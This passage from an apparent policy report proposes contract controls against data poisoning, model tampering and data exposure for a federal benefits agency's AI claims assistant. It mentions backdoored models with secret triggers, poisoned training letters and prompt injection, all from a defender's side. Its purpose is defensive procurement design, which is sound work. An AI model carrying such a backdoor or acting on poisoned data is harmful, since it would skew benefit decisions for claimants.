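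A requirement to keep the model version fixed is harder to verify, because the agency has to trust the provider about which version is running. It is also harder to enforce, because the integrator can't keep a model available after its developer retires it. The contract should therefore let the agency reject an unsuitable replacement and move to another model without a penalty.

### An AI bill of materials

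An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list of a product's software. Congress's explanatory statement for the 2026 defense law said that policies on software bills of materials "should also apply, where feasible, to AI systems," as Courtney notes. He proposes a list with seven parts, but an integrator could supply some of them much more fully than others:

| Part of Courtney's list | What the claims assistant's integrator could supply |
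|---|---|
| Model card: design, origin, performance and known biases | The developer's card, plus its own results for the assistant |
| Data card: sources, coverage and labeling of training and test data | Full details for the letters, but only what the developer discloses for pretraining |
| Training history: settings, computers and intermediate versions | Full details for fine-tuning, and usually little for pretraining |
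| Pretrained models used, with their origins and licenses | A full list, if its suppliers know and disclose the origins |
| Software packages | A full list, which tools can generate automatically |
| Results of adversarial tests | Results for the finished assistant |
| The government's rights in each component | A full list |

The list of pretrained models is probably the most valuable part for an agency. It could reveal that a product with an American name contains a Chinese open-weight model. It could also expose a legal problem, because some popular models, as Courtney points out, have licenses that prohibit commercial or government use. Standard formats for the list already exist, since CycloneDX and SPDX, the two most common formats for software lists, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024.

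Checking that the list is accurate is harder. Automated tools can compare the software list with what is installed on the server. A specialist with the model files can often check whether a fine-tuned model came from the original on the list, because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. Nobody outside the developer can check a description of private pretraining data in the same way. The integrator should also have to update the list with every release, because an old list would help little after another attack like the one on LiteLLM.

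### Controls on government data

A provider can easily avoid training on an agency's data. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, warned that major providers' standard terms almost certainly conflicted with parts of GSA's June draft, including its training ban. A conflict over training is more likely for consumer products than for business ones. OpenAI, for example, has excluded data sent through its API from training by default since March 2023.

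Feedback is a less obvious way for agency data to reach the provider. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), commercial licenses universally let vendors use customer feedback, including thumbs-up ratings and error reports, to improve their products. A caseworker who rates a draft might send the draft to the provider along with the rating. The integrator can turn off the rating buttons or keep the ratings in the agency's own system.

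The agency can't watch a provider's training runs, so it can't easily tell whether the provider is obeying a ban on training on agency data. It could put invented claimants into its prompts and later ask the provider's next model about them. But models rarely memorize a detail that appears only once, so a model that doesn't recognize the claimants would prove little. Retention limits are a better safeguard, because a provider can't train on data it has already discarded.

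Commercial providers offer both data separation and zero retention. FedRAMP made data separation a condition of its priority route for AI services, and ChatGPT Enterprise has completed that route. The agency can check separation by setting up two test accounts and trying to read each one's files from the other. Zero retention leaves the provider with no logs to search after an incident, but the integrator can write its own logs to storage that the agency controls.

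The access-log requirement in GSA's June draft was too broad. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors' employees would have to record every use of an AI tool, which it called operationally unworkable. It also pointed out that the draft restricted human access to the model's answers, which a contractor's staff may have to read to do their jobs on a services contract. Both objections are fair, but neither applies to logs that automatically record when administrators and support engineers open stored data. To check that this logging works, the agency can ask an engineer to open a test file and then look for the entry in the log.

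Deleting data is easy, but no record can prove that every copy is gone. Zava suggests agreeing on the form of the deletion record before signing the contract, so that it covers fine-tuned weights and indexes as well as uploaded files. The agency can also hold the encryption key itself, an option that major cloud providers already sell. Destroying the key makes the encrypted copies unreadable but doesn't affect any copy that someone saved after decrypting it.

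### Testing rights and incident notice

The GSA clause gives an agency the right to test the working system. The agency should also ask for access to any model files the integrator holds and for permission to attack the assistant. The integrator may need the model provider's consent for the attacks and should get it before award. Courtney would require a system to pass adversarial testing before approval, because the Pentagon could otherwise approve one that performs well but is easy to attack. Requiring this before acceptance also gives the agency its strongest remedy, refusing the system and not paying for it.

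Incident notice is weaker because a contractor can report only what it discovers. The duty can also become mostly paperwork. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that one incident could require separate reports under FedRAMP, CISA, defense and GSA rules, each with its own timetable, and that GSA's draft never defined an AI incident. An agency can accept a copy of a report the contractor has already written for someone else, and can define the incidents it wants reported, such as an unauthorized change to the letters, the index, the weights or the system prompt. Unlike the 72-hour notice in the GSA clause, the duty should apply whether or not anyone broke the contract.

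The table applies the four tests to all 12 controls:

| Main threat | Control | Contractor can perform it | Agency can observe it | Reaches whoever controls the risk | Usable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Provenance records for fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes, with an altered test letter | Yes | Retrain from the original model |
| Poisoning | Write controls on the index | Yes | Yes, by trying an unapproved change | Yes | Restore an earlier version |
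| Poisoning and tampering | AI bill of materials | Partly | Software yes, pretraining data no | Only suppliers that disclose | Reject the component |
| Tampering | Signed model files | Yes, if it holds the files | Yes, with an altered test file | Not the provider of a hosted model | Refuse to load the file |
| Tampering | Fixed versions and notice of change | If the developer offers them | Partly | Only through the developer's terms | Suspend use or switch models |
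| Tampering and exposure | Limits on agent permissions | Yes | Yes, by trying a forbidden action | Yes | Disconnect the assistant |
| Exposure | No training on Government Data | Yes | Poorly | Yes, if flowed down | Damages, but the data stays in the model |
| Exposure | Segregation and retention limits | Yes | Separation yes, retention partly | Yes, if flowed down | Suspend use and move the data |
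| Exposure | Access logs | Yes | Yes, with a test file | Integrator and hosts | Withdraw access |
| Exposure | Deletion | Yes | Poorly, unless the agency holds the key | Yes, if flowed down | Destroy the key |
| All three | Government test access | Yes | Yes | Hosted models only through an interface | Refuse acceptance or suspend use |
| All three | Incident notice | Only for incidents it discovers | Poorly | Only companies bound by the duty | Weak, because notice comes after the harm |

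### What the controls cost

Good cost figures are scarce. Courtney gives no estimates for his proposals and calls that a limitation. The cheapest controls are probably hashing, signing, version histories and permission limits, because the software already exists and the integrator only has to set it up once. Outside assessments, such as those for FedRAMP, cost much more.

Costs that don't shrink with the contract hurt small firms most. If a set of controls costs $80,000 a year in staff time, that is 2% of a $4 million annual contract but 16% of a $500,000 one. A small integrator also has less power to change a large developer's terms, and it may have little time to try. Ramsden and Loring reported that GSA Schedule contractors would have 60 days to accept the new clause once it was final. PSC had asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens.

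An agency can reduce these costs without dropping the controls. A small integrator can build on a cloud service that already has an authorization. DoD (2025) explains in its AI cybersecurity guidance that a model can sometimes inherit protections from the infrastructure it runs on. The agency can also provide the hashing program, the test claims and a template for the bill of materials, so that bidders don't each have to create their own.

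Requirements can also vary with risk. Courtney proposes three levels for the Pentagon, from a 72-hour automated check for chatbots and document summarizers to a full review for weapons. A civilian agency could base the levels on what an AI assistant is allowed to do. One that only drafts letters for a caseworker needs fewer controls than one that changes payment details. The agency could also ask bidders to price the expensive controls separately, so it knows what each one costs before deciding whether to require it.

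### A guarantee that the model is free of poisoning

An agency might reasonably want the contractor to guarantee that a model contains no poisoned data, because the contractor chose the model and can investigate it more easily than the agency can. A guarantee would also make the contractor pay for hidden defects without proof that it was careless, as product warranties often do.

But no contractor can know that such a guarantee is true, because no test can rule out a backdoor. Careful suppliers would refuse to sign or charge heavily for the risk, while careless ones might sign anyway. The agency might not recover much money under the guarantee either. It would have to show that poisoning caused the bad decisions, and a small integrator might go bankrupt before paying for thousands of them.

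A workable substitute starts with the certification that NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend. That certification covers only known compromised data, so the agency should also ask how the developer looked for compromised data. The integrator can then give a warranty limited to its own work. Under that warranty, if the integrator skips an agreed check on the letters, it pays the cost of reopening the affected decisions, up to a stated amount.

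### Full disclosure of pretraining data

If developers fully disclosed their training data, every customer could check whether its model had been trained on the poisoned pages each time researchers discovered a new attack. Fully open models show that such disclosure is technically possible.

A commercial developer will usually refuse to disclose its training data, because its choice of data is a trade secret and publishing it could invite copyright claims. The claims assistant's integrator can't disclose the data either, because it has never seen it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted a safe harbor for contractors whose model providers refuse to cooperate. Such protection is fair if the integrator disclosed the refusal before award. A blanket exemption would go too far, because it would give the integrator little reason to look for a more open provider.

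The agency can instead ask for a summary of the types of sources, the date collection ended and the filters the developer used. It can also ask the developer to agree to search its training data on request. If researchers discover 250 poisoned pages, the developer would have, say, ten business days to report whether it trained on any of them. The agency would have to trust the answer, but it would have a specific written statement that could support a False Claims Act case if the developer lied. This works only if the developer has a contract somewhere in the supply chain. An agency that needs to inspect the data itself should choose a fully open model and accept that it may be less capable.

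### A ban on every foreign component

A complete ban on foreign components would be simple to state, would not depend on unreliable tests for backdoors, and would exclude suppliers that a hostile government could order to sabotage their products.

The ban fails because almost no contractor could comply. Programmers all over the world write open-source software, and Python, the main language of AI, began at a research institute in Amsterdam. An integrator that took the ban literally could hardly build the claims assistant. Even a team of lawyers might not be able to establish the nationality of everyone who contributed to the assistant's software packages.

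A narrower rule could exclude models and hosting services that come from named developers or countries, and require the integrator to list the origin of every model. Software packages would go through the same security checks wherever they came from. GSA's June draft also required contractors to certify whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that commercial providers typically don't share this information with customers. The agency should therefore ask for this information before award, when it can still choose another model.

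### Removal of learned data from weights

The case for removing learned data from a model is strongest when the agency has made a mistake, because the people the data describes have done nothing wrong. For example, an employee might send a provider a file of claimants' diagnoses, which the provider then trains on. But methods for removing learned data are unreliable, and the agency couldn't confirm that the removal had worked.

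For the claims assistant, the nearest substitute is to remove personal details before fine-tuning and, if a diagnosis still gets through, to fine-tune the original model again on corrected letters. A provider won't repeat pretraining for one customer, so for general-purpose models the agency has to rely on keeping its data out of training.

### Redrafting a poisoning clause

Suppose the claims assistant's draft contract contains this sentence: "The contractor shall protect the system from data poisoning." It doesn't identify the data, the protection or the company responsible. An integrator with antivirus software and staff training could argue that it had complied. The agency could replace the sentence with six requirements, whose deadlines and amounts the parties would negotiate:

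| Requirement | Responsible party | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on letters that match the agency's hashed export, after an agreed program has removed personal details. Stop training if any letter fails to match. | Integrator and any subcontractor that handles the letters | A signed report for each run, and a trial in which the agency plants ten altered letters | The integrator retrains the original model at its own expense, and the agency pays only after a successful trial |
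| Identify the original model, its source and its hash or version. Supply the developer's certification about known compromised data, or disclose its refusal. | Integrator, with the developer's certification if it will give one | The AI bill of materials and the signed certification | The agency rejects the model before fine-tuning begins |
| Block any change to the policy index that two authorized agency employees have not approved. Keep every version. | Integrator for the software, agency for the approvals | The change log, and an attempt by one employee to make a change alone | The integrator restores a clean version within four hours, and the agency withholds payment until the block works |
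| Let the agency run private test claims before acceptance and after every model change, including claims that differ only in the clinic's name. | Integrator for access, agency for the tests | The assistant's recommendations on each set of claims | The agency suspends use, and the integrator explains the result or replaces the model within ten business days |
| Report any suspected unauthorized change to the letters, index, weights or prompts within 72 hours of discovery, whether or not anyone broke the contract. | Integrator and its subcontractors | A report listing the affected records, with the logs preserved | The agency suspends use, and the integrator pays any added cost that a late report caused |
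| Give the agency a sealed copy of the training letters, the test records and, where licenses allow, the weights before deleting its own copies. | Integrator | A successful trial restoration before final payment | The agency withholds final payment |

An express warranty would support the first and third requirements. If the integrator skipped either check, it would pay up to $1.2 million to reopen the affected claims, enough for 8,000 claims at $150 each.

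Suppose an insider alters 90 of the 50,000 letters before training. The program finds that those 90 don't match the agency's export and stops. The agency doesn't have to prove who changed them or why, and the integrator can't argue about whether its general security was good enough. If the integrator turned the check off, the missing report would be evidence of a breach of contract.

Removing a name changes a letter's hash, so the agency has to be able to run the agreed program on its own copy and get exactly the same training set. If the integrator used a language model to rewrite the letters, the results could vary between runs, and the comparison would no longer work. The parties would then have to hash the rewritten letters after someone had reviewed them.

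The sealed copy helps if someone discovers a fraud years after the contract ends. The developer of a hosted model probably won't hand over the weights, but the agency would still have the letters and test results. Under the GSA clause, the contracting officer should authorize the arrangement in writing so that it doesn't conflict with the deletion duty.

The six requirements protect much less against poisoned data in the developer's pretraining set, because the clinic test would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. A contractor can still sign the redrafted clause honestly, since it doesn't guarantee protection against such poisoning.

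### What stays with the agency

The agency still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Federal information security law makes agency heads responsible for protecting systems that contractors run for their agencies. DoD applies its AI guidance to such systems and lets its organizations adapt the recommended controls, but an official must assess and authorize each system. The organization must also document any departure from the standard controls and track unresolved risks until it closes them. DoD recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at each reauthorization, in case the system now handles more sensitive information.

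The benefits agency also controls much of the source material. It has to remove known fraudulent letters before exporting the archive, keep its policy documents accurate and choose who can approve changes. It needs someone who can run the sample claims and understand the results, since the right to test only helps if the agency uses it. It has to stop employees from pasting claimants' files into public chatbots, which the integrator's contract doesn't cover.

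Some failures will happen even if every company fulfills its contract. An undetected backdoor may already be in the original model, a new prompt injection may get past the filters, or the integrator may go out of business. The agency needs a way to process claims without the assistant and should practice using it. A claimant who loses benefits because of a poisoned draft will appeal to the agency, which has to correct the decision whether or not it recovers money from the integrator.
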